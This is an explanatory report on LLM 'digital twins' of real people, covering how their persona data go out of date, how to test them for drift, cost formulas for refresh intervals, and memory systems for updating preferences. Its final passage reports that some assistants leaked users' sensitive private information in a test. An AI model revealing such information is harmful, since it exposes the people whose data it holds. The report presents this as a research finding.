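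Suppliers can also update a model without changing its name. Lin warns that identical prompts may then produce different responses a few months apart, so evidence of the model's reliability applies only to the version tested. Evidence on how often this matters is mixed. Lin cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's own personality scores stayed stable over about four months and two versions. Park and colleagues found that the current version of GPT-4o scored 66% for the 50 participants, compared with 67% for the 2024 twins, which also had some extra material in their prompts. Overall accuracy hardly changed in two years, although many individual answers may have changed.

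Few other studies can settle the matter because, as *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) points out, research on synthetic respondents usually tests only one version of each model. The most useful evidence would come from asking the same twins the same questions on successive versions, with several runs on each version to distinguish the update's effects from noise.

A model upgrade can easily hide the ageing of a twin's persona data. Suppose a new twin matches 65 of 100 answers from the person it copies, and two years later it matches only 62 because the person has changed. If the operator then installs a model that adds five points, the twin scores 67 and appears more accurate than when it was new. But its persona data are still two years old, and the new model would probably score higher with fresh data. Running the same persona data on both models on the same day would show that the upgrade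 added five points.

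## How to detect that a twin no longer matches the person

An operator cannot rely on the latest accuracy score alone, because a better base model can offset the accuracy lost as a twin's persona data goes out of date. To separate the two effects, the operator needs a fixed set of questions that both the person and the twin answer at recorded dates. Nobody seems to have tracked the same twins this way over several years, so the procedure below combines methods that researchers have tested separately.

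### Choosing the probe questions

The probes should cover the subjects the twin will be asked about in use, with a separate score for each. The combined twins of Park and colleagues matched 81% of people's answers about facts and behaviour but 69% of their answers on social and moral questions. A single score for both would fall if the operator added more moral questions, even if the twin matched the person as well as before on each subject.

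Good test questions are ones that different people answer differently but each person answers consistently. If nearly everybody gives the same answer to a question, a twin that had lost all information about its source person would still get it right. In the Dutch panel study *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, personas were most accurate on questions with little variation and for people with common patterns of answers. If people answer a question almost at random, the twin's score on it is low from the start and has little room to fall. Questions about a few plain facts, such as job and marital status, are also worth including because they show which circumstances have changed.

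The operator must keep the answers to the probes out of the persona data, or the twin can copy them. Removing the exact question may not be enough if the data also includes the answer to a nearly identical one. Park and colleagues compared 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, using a language model and then human reviewers, and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. Withholding probes also leaves out answers that would make good persona data. As a compromise, the operator can withhold a core set permanently and replace the other probes after use, adding their answers to the persona data.

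### Recording a baseline and asking again

The person answers the probes soon after giving the persona data, and again two weeks later. The twin answers them several times, each in a new conversation. The operator saves every answer with the date, the full prompt, the settings and the exact name of the base model.

The two-week retest measures how consistent the person is. The second set of answers is also a fairer baseline for scoring the twin, because a passing mood may have affected both the persona data and the first answers.

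Test dates matter because a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the same fixed version of a model in June and August and found that one component of its bias had halved while a related one had not changed at all. A single summary score could have hidden this. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an effect that averaged 1.18 across eight runs on GPT-4o in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers attribute this to a silent update, but it is a single case, and a software fault could also produce a result of exactly zero.

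The person then answers the probes again regularly, perhaps once a year, before seeing any of the twin's answers. The twin should answer them at least that often, and whenever the base model changes. Repeating the probes is cheap compared with building the twin. Park and colleagues paid participants about 12 cents per answer in the second wave, so 50 probes would cost about $6 per person. An answer from a combined twin cost less than one cent.

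At each repeat, the operator also scores the persistence forecast, which uses the person's baseline answers to predict her new ones. If her baseline answers match her new ones as often after a year as they did after two weeks, there is no sign that she has changed, and a fall in the twin's score suggests a problem with the model or the prompt. If both scores fall, she probably has changed.

Persistence, which predicts that a person will repeat their last answer, is also an alternative to the twin on any question the person has already answered, and it becomes more accurate with each new wave. In the three-wave consumer panel of Lin and colleagues, people's first-wave answers differed from their third-wave sentiment, measured eight weeks later, by a typical 29.1 index points, and their second-wave answers differed from it by 24.8.

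People who stop answering can distort the comparison. In Park and colleagues' study, about 28% of the participants whom the recruitment firm invited back did not complete the second wave. Their combined twins had matched 68.3% of their first answers, compared with 72.8% for those who completed it. If an operator scored everybody at the start but only the remaining participants later, accuracy would rise by about 1.3 points without any twin improving. Comparing the same people at both dates avoids this, but it cannot show whether the people who left had changed more than those who stayed.

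### Separating the model from the person

The four-cell comparison keeps the persona data and prompt fixed and scores an old and a new base model against both old and new human answers. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Base model | Match with the people's 2026 answers | Match with the people's 2028 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 model | 73% | 70% |
| 2028 model | 71% | 67% |

The 3-point loss along the top row comes from the people, since only the human answers differ there. The new model accounts for the 2-point loss down the left column, where only the model differs. These losses add up to 5 points, but the twins in use lost 6, falling from 73% to 67%.

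The extra point arises because the new model falls further behind the old one when people have changed. Perhaps it follows the persona data more closely, so outdated details do more harm. The share of the loss assigned to each cause therefore depends on which change is counted first. Counting the change in people first assigns 3 points to people and 3 to the model, while counting the model change first assigns 4 to people and 2 to the model. Averaging the two orders gives 3.5 points for people and 2.5 for the model. With only a few thousand answers, though, the extra point could easily be due to chance.

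The comparison is most useful when the new model is better. If the bottom row read 78% and 75%, accuracy would rise from 73% to 75% after the upgrade, but the top row would still show the 3-point loss.

To fill the table, the operator needs only a new set of human answers and one set of runs on the new model, which fills the bottom row. The operator can score the twins' saved 2026 answers against the new human answers even if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. The human answers should preferably include another two-week retest, because the scores in the right-hand column would also fall if people had merely become less consistent.

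A newer model may simulate people less accurately than the one it replaces. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested three successive releases of Meta's Llama on 14 pairs of survey measures. The two older releases got the direction of the relationship right for 13 pairs and the newest for only 10. Fourteen pairs are too few to rank the releases, but the result is a good reason to run the probes before an upgrade goes live.

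### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the operator wants to detect a fall in agreement from 73% to 70%. For two separate sets of answers, the standard formula is

answers per wave = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The result is about 3,550 answers per wave. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many.

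The formula treats all answers as independent, but some people are easier to predict than others, so 50 answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of 50 people. Park and colleagues' confidence interval for their combined twins implies that accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of about 6 points, whereas chance alone would produce a standard deviation of less than 4 points over 150 questions. Given these figures, a study with 50 probes per person would need about 50% more answers, or roughly 5,400 from 110 people.

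Asking the same people the same questions on both dates considerably reduces the number of answers needed, because only answers that change between a match and a miss affect the result. If 9 answers in 100 go from a match to a miss and 6 go the other way, agreement falls by 3 points, and about 1,300 pairs of answers are enough to detect the drop. That is 26 people answering 50 questions each on both dates, or somewhat more people if a few of them account for most of the change.

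A test of one person's twin with 50 probes can reliably detect only large drops in accuracy. A twin with a true accuracy of 73% would score between 61% and 85% on most sets of 50 probes. If the operator knew the baseline exactly, accuracy would have to fall by about 18 points, to 55%, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the baseline came from one set of 50 answers, the drop would have to be around 25 points. With 200 probes and a known baseline, it would still have to be 9 points. A typical person's twin probably loses only a few points in two years, so an annual check of 50 questions will usually miss a decline that small. It can still detect a religious conversion or a complete change of politics, if the probes cover those subjects.

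### Pooling people and adding up small losses

An operator with many twins can pool their results. With 100 people and 50 probes each, the operator can detect a fall of a few points that would be invisible in any one twin. But the pooled figure cannot show who has changed. A fall of 3 points could mean that every twin lost 3 points, or that one twin in ten lost 30 and the rest lost nothing. Testing each twin separately does not solve this, because among 1,000 unchanged twins, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about 25 as worse and 25 as better.

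A hierarchical model estimates each twin's accuracy as a weighted average of its own score and the group's, with more weight on its own score when the person has answered more probes. Given the variation in Park and colleagues' data, a score from 50 probes would get a weight of about one-third. If the group averages 73% and one twin scores 55%, the model would estimate that twin's accuracy at about 67%.

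A model that pulls extreme scores towards the group average gives a sensible estimate for most people, since much of an extreme score is usually luck. The estimate is wrong for the few whose lives have changed drastically, because they no longer resemble the group. Adding events such as a divorce or a new job to the model would help, but only when the operator hears about them.

Cumulative-sum charts, which engineers developed to monitor factory production, add up small losses over time. The operator sets a reference level halfway between the baseline and the lowest acceptable score. After each wave, the chart adds the shortfall from that level to a running total that can't go below zero:

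new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + reference level − latest score)

For a baseline of 73% and a limit of 70%, the reference level is 71.5%. Suppose a panel supplies 500 answers a month and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 6 points. Scores of 70%, 71%, 69%, 70% and 70% would bring the total to 1.5, 2.0, 4.5, 6.0 and 7.5, setting off the alarm in the fifth month. No single score here would be clear evidence of a fall to 70%, since chance moves a monthly score by about 2 points. If nothing had changed and the monthly results were independent, a false alarm would occur once in several decades.

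The chart also works for one person, but slowly. With 50 probes every three months and an alarm threshold that keeps false alarms similarly rare, it would take about two years on average to detect a fall of 6 points. The chart cannot identify the cause, because an unannounced model update and a real change of opinion raise the total in the same way. After an alarm, the operator should therefore return to the four-cell comparison.

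### What an average conceals

An average over 50 probes gives a question about breakfast cereal the same weight as one about life support, so the operator should list the few answers the twin must get right and check each one separately. Asking the person these questions several times is more useful than asking many different questions.

Suppose that 5% of people have changed their position on such a question, that people who haven't changed still give a different answer one time in five, and that people who have changed give the new answer four times in five. After one answer that differs from the old one, the chance that the person has really changed is 17%. After two such answers it is 46%, and after three it is 77%. These figures assume the answers are independent. Someone who remembers her last answer may repeat it without having changed, so the questions should be several weeks apart.

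Subgroups also need their own baselines. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) compares how warmly real and simulated Americans rated the Democratic Party on a scale from 0 to 100. An older model, Falcon-40B, gave ratings that were 3 points too low for independents but 18 points too low for Democrats. Differences in accuracy between groups can also come from the people themselves. In Park and colleagues' study, the twins were least accurate for people without a high school diploma and those with the lowest incomes, but these groups also changed their own answers most over two weeks. An operator who compared these groups with the overall average might wrongly conclude that their twins had become outdated faster.

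Accuracy for individuals and accuracy for the whole population can move in opposite directions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found this in a sample of 340 people. One reason is that weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement, rises when predicted answers are more spread out as well as when they are more accurate. The study recommends reporting kappa with the size of the errors and the spread of the predictions. In the Dutch panel study, even personas that matched about half of people's answers sorted those people into groups hardly better than chance in nearly every test. A company that uses twins to divide customers into market segments should therefore test the segments directly.

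A twin's stated confidence needs to be checked both for calibration and for whether its forecasts beat a simple baseline. A twin is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Park and colleagues had the model give a probability for each possible answer, for 200 participants. The twins with only demographic facts were almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts were barely better than the baseline of using the sample's overall distribution of answers for everyone. On a scale where that baseline scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, they scored 0.03, compared with 0.28 for the combined twins.

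Good calibration is not evidence that a twin still contains information about its source person. A static twin may also become overconfident as it ages, because nothing in its prompt shows that the person has changed. If its average confidence stays at 73% while its accuracy falls to 70%, it is 3 points overconfident. An agent that acts without asking whenever its confidence is high would then make more mistakes than its user agreed to.

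### How many human answers a twin can replace

For a company that uses twins to save on surveys, the practical test is how many fewer people it has to ask. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) calls this statistical substitutability. Twins pass for a particular quantity, such as an average opinion or the effect of an advertisement, if a smaller human sample plus the twins' answers estimates it at least as precisely as the full human sample would. The combined estimate must also remain valid for the population being studied.

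The method works by correcting the twins with answers from real people:

estimate = λ × (average answer of the extra twins) + average of (human answer − λ × that person's twin's answer)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the twins get. The last average covers the people who answered for themselves and removes any error that all the twins share. If every twin's answer is 2 points too high, the first part of the estimate is 2λ too high and the second part is 2λ too low.

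The twins make the estimate more precise only if they predict which people will answer above or below the average. Even an unlimited number of twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers. In an experiment, researchers have to calculate ρ within each condition, because twins can reproduce the average effect of a treatment without predicting who responds to it.

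If a study planned for N₀ people but surveyed only n, twins can make up the difference only when

ρ² > 1 − n / N₀

Replacing one person in ten therefore takes a correlation above 0.32, and replacing half takes one above 0.71. The number of extra twins required is

extra twins = n × (N₀ − n) / [n − N₀ × (1 − ρ²)]

If a company surveys 900 of 1,000 planned people and the twins' answers correlate with people's answers at 0.40, it needs 1,500 extra twins to replace the missing 100. This saves money only if the company already has the twins, because each one needs persona data from a real person.

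Wang and colleagues applied the test to 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. The median correlation within conditions was 0.028, and the highest was 0.260, which could reduce variance by at most 6.7%. In 500 simulated studies of each experiment, the twins never made up for losing 10% of the participants.

Twins that reproduced people's average behavior did not always match the individuals they copied. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins, but the correlation between people and their twins within conditions was only 0.003. The twins therefore contained almost no information about which people differed from the average. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

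The researchers also tested the twins on how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, a subject that should have suited the twins better because party membership is directly relevant. The best of six models reached an average correlation of 0.222, but the largest reduction in variance was only 6.9%.

These results probably understate how well twins can do on ordinary opinion questions, since most of the experiments concern biases in judgement, where twins tend to do badly. A correlation of 0.55, which seems possible for General Social Survey opinions, would allow a reduction of up to 30%. As a twin ages, that gain would shrink faster than the correlation, because the gain depends on the correlation squared. If two-year stability is 0.94, the correlation falls by 6% over two years and the possible gain by 12%.

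With this method, aged twins don't bias the result as long as the human answers are current. The correction accounts for any shift in the average, and λ shrinks as the twins become less informative. A company that surveys some of the source people every time it queries the twins also learns each time how closely the twins still match them. A correction from two years ago can't be relied on to prevent bias, because the twins' errors may have changed since then.

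### Corrections and overridden decisions

When an agent acts for its user, the user's corrections are evidence of how well it matches them, and collecting them requires no survey. The system can record the date each time the user rewrites a message, returns a purchase or reverses a decision. These corrections concern real choices and arrive every day, so they may reveal a sudden change months before the next set of probes.

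The rate of corrections is a biased measure of errors because users correct only the errors they notice. Suppose an agent gets 10 decisions in 100 wrong and its user notices half of them, which gives 5 corrections. A year later it gets 15 in 100 wrong, but the user has come to trust it and notices only 30% of them, so corrections fall to 4.5. The agent appears to have improved, although it makes 50% more errors.

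Other habits add to the bias. Users are more likely to reverse an expensive purchase than to correct a slightly wrong tone in an email. Some accept whatever the agent proposes because changing it takes effort, and the most dissatisfied may stop using it and so make no corrections. An override may also reflect temporary circumstances rather than a lasting preference, as when someone cancels dinner with friends because she is ill.

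Automatic monitors can look for signs of drift that users miss, but they also miss some. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) had a language model label where a voice assistant for older adults departed from its written protocol. The model found 15 of the 30 departures that human reviewers had marked and raised no false alarms. A twin's departures from a person's preferences are probably harder to detect, because a monitor that relies on the same outdated persona data as the twin has no record of what has changed.

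Random audits avoid much of this bias. The system picks a few decisions at random, perhaps 2 in every 100, and asks the user to make them before seeing the twin's choices. The error rate then doesn't depend on what the user notices, and it covers the kinds of decisions the twin makes in practice. At 500 decisions a month, this would yield 50 comparisons in five months, which is again enough to detect only a large drop in one twin's accuracy.

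## When and how to refresh a twin

An operator who has measured a twin's loss of fidelity still has to decide whether a refresh is worth its cost. Nobody seems to have compared refresh schedules on real people and their twins, so the intervals given here are inferred from how fast people change and from assumed costs.

### Schedules, measured losses and events

A fixed schedule is the simplest trigger because it requires no monitoring, but it uses the same interval for everyone, however much their lives change. Refreshing every four years would waste money on a woman whose life has barely changed. If another woman divorced a year after a refresh, her twin would still list her as married for the next three years.

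An operator can instead refresh a twin only when a test shows that its fidelity has dropped. This works for a panel of hundreds of people but works badly for one person's agent, because a short test of a single twin detects only large drops.

Events are a natural trigger for a refresh on subjects that depend on the news. Lin and colleagues picked ten months between 2014 and 2026 by the size of the news and market movements, without looking at the American consumer sentiment index. The index typically moved by 7.8 points in those months, compared with 4.2 points over the whole period. They also found that the ten largest of the index's 147 monthly moves made up 41% of the squared month-to-month variation, but this is weaker evidence because those ten would account for about a third even if the moves followed a normal curve.

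Different events also affect different people. Among the simulated households, stockholders reacted most to falls in share prices, and younger adults to trouble in the labour market. An operator could save money by refreshing only the groups that an event is likely to affect. But a group's average can shift while most of its members keep their answers, as happened in the 2026 election panel.

Life events mostly change facts about a person, such as where she works or whom she lives with. Their average effects on personality are small, so a retirement is a good reason to update the twin's employment data immediately, but not to repeat a personality questionnaire.

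A refresh can also come too soon after an event. When American gasoline prices rose towards $5 a gallon in 2022, sentiment in the simulation fell further among lower-income households than among others, and the gap narrowed again once the price dropped below $4. If an operator had refreshed the twins that June and not again, the twins would have kept showing the wider gap, which lasted only a few months.

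An operator can combine triggers for refreshing a twin. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) describes AutoPersonas, a system for personas whose lives continue to develop. Its daily processes detect sudden changes, such as a relocation, and its weekly and monthly processes detect weak signals that recur. The same division would suit a twin, with the operator updating facts as they change and reviewing attitudes less often.

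The polling company YouGov sells access to twins of individual members of its panel. It says the underlying data are "continuously updated" from more than 30 million people, and its product page says that access to the panel "keeps profiles fresh". The pages making these claims don't give the age of a typical member's data or compare fresh twins with old ones. A panel of that size can receive new answers every minute even if many of its members have answered nothing for a year. YouGov also says that the product cannot replace tracking studies, which measure change in opinion over time.

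### The cheapest interval

The best fixed interval balances the cost of refreshing against the cost of an ageing twin's errors. Let c be the cost of one refresh. Suppose that ageing costs the operator nothing on the day of the refresh, and that the yearly cost of the added errors then grows by k dollars every year. After t years the loss runs at k × t dollars a year, so over an interval of T years it adds up to k × T² / 2. Dividing everything by T gives the average cost per year:

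yearly cost = c / T + k × T / 2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative, −c / T² + k / 2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c / k)

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the two-hour interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. With c = $60 and k = $10 per year per year, T is √12, or about 3.5 years, and the average cost is about $35 a year.

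The exact interval makes little difference to the cost. Refreshing every two years would cost $40 a year, and refreshing every five years would cost $37. An interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the cost by only 25%. Because the best interval depends on the square root of k, an operator would have to misjudge k by a factor of four to get the interval that wrong.

That tolerance is useful because k is hard to estimate. k is the share of the twin's information about the person that goes out of date each year, multiplied by the yearly cost of losing all that information. A typical opinion in the General Social Survey (GSS) loses about 3% of its correlation a year. At that rate, k is $10 if we assume, for this example, that losing all the information would cost about $333 a year.

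Figures from Ivanic, a market researcher, suggest a lower value for some twins. Ivanic's *When does good data go bad?* estimates the costs and savings of a synthetic panel about power toothbrushes. Building the panel from 1,000 hour-long interviews costs up to about $50,000, or $50 per person, and each survey it replaces would have cost $15,000 including professional fees. The panel therefore pays for itself after three or four surveys. If it replaces one survey every quarter, it saves $60 per twin each year. With a 3% yearly loss, k is $1.80 and the best interval between refreshes is about seven and a half years.

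However, this values the twins only at the price of the surveys they replace. A company that launches a bad product because of outdated answers loses far more than the price of a survey, so k should include the cost of such mistakes. Ivanic, who runs a market research firm, expects panels on pop music to go out of date much sooner than panels on diagnosing lung disease. He says more research is needed to find out whether the decay takes days, months or years.

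### When the loss levels off or jumps

The formula assumes that the loss keeps growing at the same pace. But if 70% of the differences between people are permanent, as in the earlier curve with a floor, a twin that captures the permanent and changeable parts in proportion can lose at most 30% of its information. For the $333 twin, accounting for this limit lengthens the best refresh interval only from about 3.5 years to 3.7, because the loss has barely begun to level off by then.

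The floor matters much more for a low-value twin. If the twin's information is worth $20 a year, the formula gives a refresh interval of about 14 years. But the floor limits the loss to $6 a year, so one refresh saves only about $51 before the twin falls back to the floor. Since a refresh costs $60, the operator should never buy one.

After a sudden event, the operator should decide when to refresh by the size of the loss instead of the date. In the main example, the yearly loss from keeping the old twin reaches about $35 at the end of the interval, which equals the average yearly cost of the whole schedule. In general, the best interval ends when these two amounts are equal. Waiting is cheaper while the loss is below that average, and the operator should refresh once the loss exceeds it.

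The same threshold applies when an event suddenly increases the loss. One year after a refresh, ageing costs $10 a year. If an event makes the twin lose about 7.5% of its information at once, that adds another $25 a year and brings the loss to the threshold. This justifies an immediate refresh if the effect will last. If the effect will disappear on its own within three months, it costs only about $6, and a refresh isn't worthwhile.

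At the threshold, the twin has lost about 10% of its information in total. For Park's combined twins, this would probably lower exact-match accuracy by only a point or two, too little for a short test of a single twin to detect. An operator with one twin therefore has to rely on typical rates of change and news of events, and use measured losses only to catch large changes that the other triggers have missed.

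### Illustrative intervals by subject

The intervals in the table are inferred from the measured rates of change in people and the assumed value of $333 a year. Nobody has tested them as schedules. The last column shows how a cheaper refresh would shorten the intervals if it restored the same accuracy.

| Subject | Yearly loss | Interval if a refresh costs $60 | Interval if it costs $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
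| Personality traits and basic values, most adults | 2% | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Typical GSS opinion | 3% | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Personality traits and basic values, people in their twenties | About 6% | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Least stable GSS opinions | About 16% | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |

The best refresh intervals differ less than the rates of change do. The least stable opinions change eight times as fast as adult personality, but the best interval for them is about a third as long, rather than an eighth. If the information were worth ten times as much, every interval would shrink to about a third of its length.

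Some subjects don't suit such a schedule. A person's job, address or opinion of the current president can change in a day, so it is better to refresh these after relevant events. For moral dilemmas and economic games, there is no good long-term estimate of how quickly answers change. Because those answers are so noisy, asking several times within a month would help more than asking once a year.

The table also assumes that the twin was accurate enough at the start to be worth preserving. For a twin that started with a correlation of only 0.20, more relevant persona data would be more useful than fresh answers to the same questions.

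### A short interview or a full one

A refresh may not require another two-hour interview. In the deletion test by Park and colleagues, a random fifth of each transcript gave 67.1% accuracy on the GSS, against 69.4% for the full transcript. That preserved about 77% of the interview's improvement over guessing the most common answer. The correlation for the Big Five personality traits fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Bullet-point summaries did better than the random fifth, at 68.7% and 0.82, which suggests that the content of the interviews matters more than the person's exact words.

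A 24-minute interview might not work as well. Random deletion leaves fragments from every part of a long conversation, including things people may say only after an hour. A short interview would have to skip subjects or cover them all briefly. The experiment also didn't test a refresh, because the remaining fifth of the interview was as old as the part that was deleted.

The result suggests that a short new interview should not replace a long old one. Dropping four-fifths of the material immediately removes 23% of the gain. Ageing would take more than eight years to remove as much at 3% a year, and about a year and a half for the least stable opinions, if the gain shrinks at the same rate as the correlation. The operator should therefore usually keep the old transcript, add the new one, and date both.

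A short refresh could concentrate on what is most likely to have changed. Park and colleagues found that interviews were better than surveys for predicting answers on background, work, religion, class and well-being, while surveys were better on the attitude sections. A few open questions would probably work best after a move or a new job, and a questionnaire would probably work best for updating political opinions. At the 12 cents per answer that the researchers paid in their second wave, $15 would buy about 125 answers.

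The questions also have to suit the twin's purpose. Park and colleagues note that interviewing people about fashion would not be worthwhile for predicting their answers about exercise. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* describes twins that were each built from a participant's interview about one product category and brand, then tested on advertisements and marketing claims. An operator of such twins could repeat a short interview whenever the market changed, without asking again about childhood or religion.

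Some refreshes need no new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* argues that companies could build twins from records they already collect, such as loyalty programmes and repeat surveys. The study tested this on a household survey, not on purchase records, so it is still unclear how well shopping data would work. Using existing records would make c very small and allow frequent updates, but only on the subjects those records cover.

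### Adding, replacing and down-weighting

A refresh can add new data to the old, replace the old data, or give them less weight. For a fact such as an address, the new data should replace the old. For opinions, it is usually better to keep both answers, because on most GSS questions the average of two answers given two years apart predicts the next answer better than the latest one alone. An interest that the person hasn't mentioned for a year is harder to update, because there is no new answer to replace it.

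Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested whether AI assistants stop using expired preferences, such as an interest in cruises after the trip is over. The assistants had access to about 30 days of a user's activity. GPT-5.5 still relied on the expired preference in 25.7% of cases when it used a written profile that it revised as it read. The figure was 51.4% with Mem0, a memory system that retrieves stored facts similar to the question, and 37% to 40% for agents that searched the user's files.

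A twin that retrieves notes by similarity can keep drawing on outdated ones. An old note about cruises closely matches a question about holidays, even if the person no longer wants to go on a cruise. Adding newer notes doesn't remove the old one, so a refresh that only adds data can leave the twin's answers unchanged.

The users in this test were synthetic, although their histories came from real social media activity. The source dataset pooled the records of about ten people with similar interests and sampled new histories from each pool. GPT-5.5 then wrote personas and conversations to match. Of 1,554 sustained interests, 77% kept recurring, 13% faded, 8% emerged and 1% were short bursts. These percentages aren't rates of change for individuals, because a new interest in a pooled history may have come from a different person. The histories also cover a month of clicks, which is very different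 from tracking opinions over years.

Other memory tests may underestimate the problem of fading interests. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) uses 40 synthetic personas, each simulated over about 17 months. Newer entries replaced 5,780 of the 5,968 entries that became inactive, and only 13 were explicitly withdrawn. A system could do well on such data by always preferring the latest statement, but still fail with a person who has lost interest in something without saying so.

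One remedy is to give a memory less weight as it ages. In *Hierarchical Memory Orchestration for Personalized Persistent Agents*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) give each memory a priority based on its importance and its similarity to the user's profile. This priority falls with the time since the agent last used the memory, but more slowly for memories with many uses. In their formula, a memory with 19 recorded uses fades about four times as slowly as one with a single use. Low-priority memories aren't deleted, because the full history stays in an archive.

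This rule measures how useful a memory has been to the agent, not whether it is still true. Each time the agent retrieves an outdated preference, the preference's use count rises and its clock restarts, so repeated use can keep the outdated preference in memory. For a twin, it would be safer to restart the clock only when the person confirms the preference.

The same system recalculates how well all the active memories match the user's profile only when the profile has moved at least 0.10 from its position at the last recalculation. This threshold saves computing time when a system revises the profile constantly. However, it only controls when the system re-sorts existing data, not when to ask the person anything, and the main experiments don't compare different thresholds. Their results mostly concern speed. The full system answered 86.4% of questions correctly in about 13 minutes, while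 searching the whole archive gave 88.8% in 56 minutes.

*TRANSMEM* (2026) stores each preference change as a record containing the old preference, the new one, the reason for the change and the date the new one took effect. For example, a record might show that a user who preferred short solo workouts switched to long outdoor activities after joining a hiking group. A model that retrieves this record doesn't have to work out which of two conflicting notes is current. The reason is also useful for a twin because it suggests which other answers may have changed.

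The method had the best overall score in every reported comparison with other memory systems on two benchmarks with synthetic users, leading by up to 4.84 points. The evidence is weaker for questions about a user's latest preferences, which matter most for a refresh. The method came first on these in two of four tests, once by only 0.15 points. Its clearest win, 82% against 71%, seems to be based on just 17 questions.

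Adding a memory system doesn't always improve an agent's decisions. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordering deliveries, choosing shops and booking travel for 56 invented users whose preferences appeared, changed or lapsed between tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without extended reasoning, succeeded in 45.6% of attempts with the full history and in about 42% to 43% with either of two memory systems. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, improved from 14.0% to 23.1% with a memory it managed itself. An operator should therefore retest the memory method after changing the base model.

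### Keeping too long and overwriting too soon

A twin that never drops an old preference becomes outdated, but one that accepts every new statement can lose a lasting preference because of a bad day. Suppose a man who loves company says after an exhausting week that he never wants to go to another party. If his twin replaces the old preference with this statement, its persona data will be less accurate than before, and it may decline invitations for months.

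Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, designed a system called CORE to avoid this second error. For each new statement, it estimates whether the statement bears on a stored preference, how ambiguous it is, and how much it conflicts with the existing profile. CORE then commits the evidence to the profile, defers it or ignores it. If it commits, the profile changes according to

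new probability ∝ old probability × e^(g × evidence)

where g, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the update. Suppose the profile gives a 90% probability that the man likes parties and 10% that he doesn't, and his complaint favours the second by 2 points on the evidence scale. At full strength, the probability that he likes parties falls to 55%. At a strength of 0.3 it falls to 83%, and if CORE defers the evidence it stays at 90%. Two such complaints at full strength would take it down to 14%.

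On constructed dialogues with ambiguous remarks, contradictions and social pressure, CORE scored 10.1 on a measure of unwanted drift in the profile, compared with 12.6 for the best earlier method. Without the choice to commit, defer or ignore, CORE's score rose to 15.4. At the start, when CORE had no established preference to compare with, it accepted 20.9% of the conflicting statements it should have rejected, compared with 11.6% later. New twins may therefore need more caution than old ones.

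However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system's caution may make it slow to follow real changes that people express only weakly. CORE also keeps no lasting store of deferred evidence. If a man gradually loses his taste for parties and mentions it once every few months, each remark may be too weak to count, and CORE doesn't add them up. *TRANSMEM* handles this better in principle, because it collects several possible signs of change before testing whether the person has changed. No experiment has followed real users for long enough to compare the two approaches.

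Limiting the scope of an update is another way to avoid both errors. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) describes a system that first narrows any change supported by only one episode, then adopts the narrower version if the evidence meets a minimum standard and defers it otherwise. In the example, the twin could record that the man avoids parties after a hard week at work, which may be true, without concluding that he has become a recluse.

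How much evidence an update needs depends on which error would be worse. The operator should replace a preference when the probability of a real change exceeds

cost of a wrong replacement / (cost of a wrong replacement + cost of keeping an outdated preference)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. In the earlier example of repeated questioning, a real change was 17% likely after one differing answer, 46% after two and 77% after three, so the operator would wait for the third. If keeping the outdated preference is ten times as harmful as the other error, the threshold falls to 9%, and one differing answer is enough. For anything important, asking the person directly is better than relying on either calculation.

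Frequent updates can also damage information that nobody meant to change. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the model dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines in its written profile at each revision. By the end, 83% of the facts it had recorded survived in some form. That share was 63% with a profile half as long and 91% with one twice as long. An operator who repeatedly summarises old summaries could lose a lasting preference even when no evidence contradicts it. Rebuilding the summary from the original interviews and dated answers would avoid most of this loss.

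### What frequent refreshes ask of the person

The formula for the cheapest interval leaves out the burden on the source person. Every refresh takes some of her time and gives the operator more information about her private life. Refreshes triggered by life events are especially intrusive, because the operator needs to hear about illnesses, divorces and lost jobs soon after they happen. A record of why a preference changed can also reveal more than the preference itself, as when a woman stops drinking because of a medical diagnosis.

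An assistant may also repeat such information where it doesn't belong. When Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants would avoid mentioning a sensitive life event, Gemini-3.5-Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of cases with the full history in its prompt and in 6.5% with a written profile. GPT-5.5 did about equally well with either. For some models, then, keeping a twin current by giving it more raw data also makes it more likely to reveal private information.

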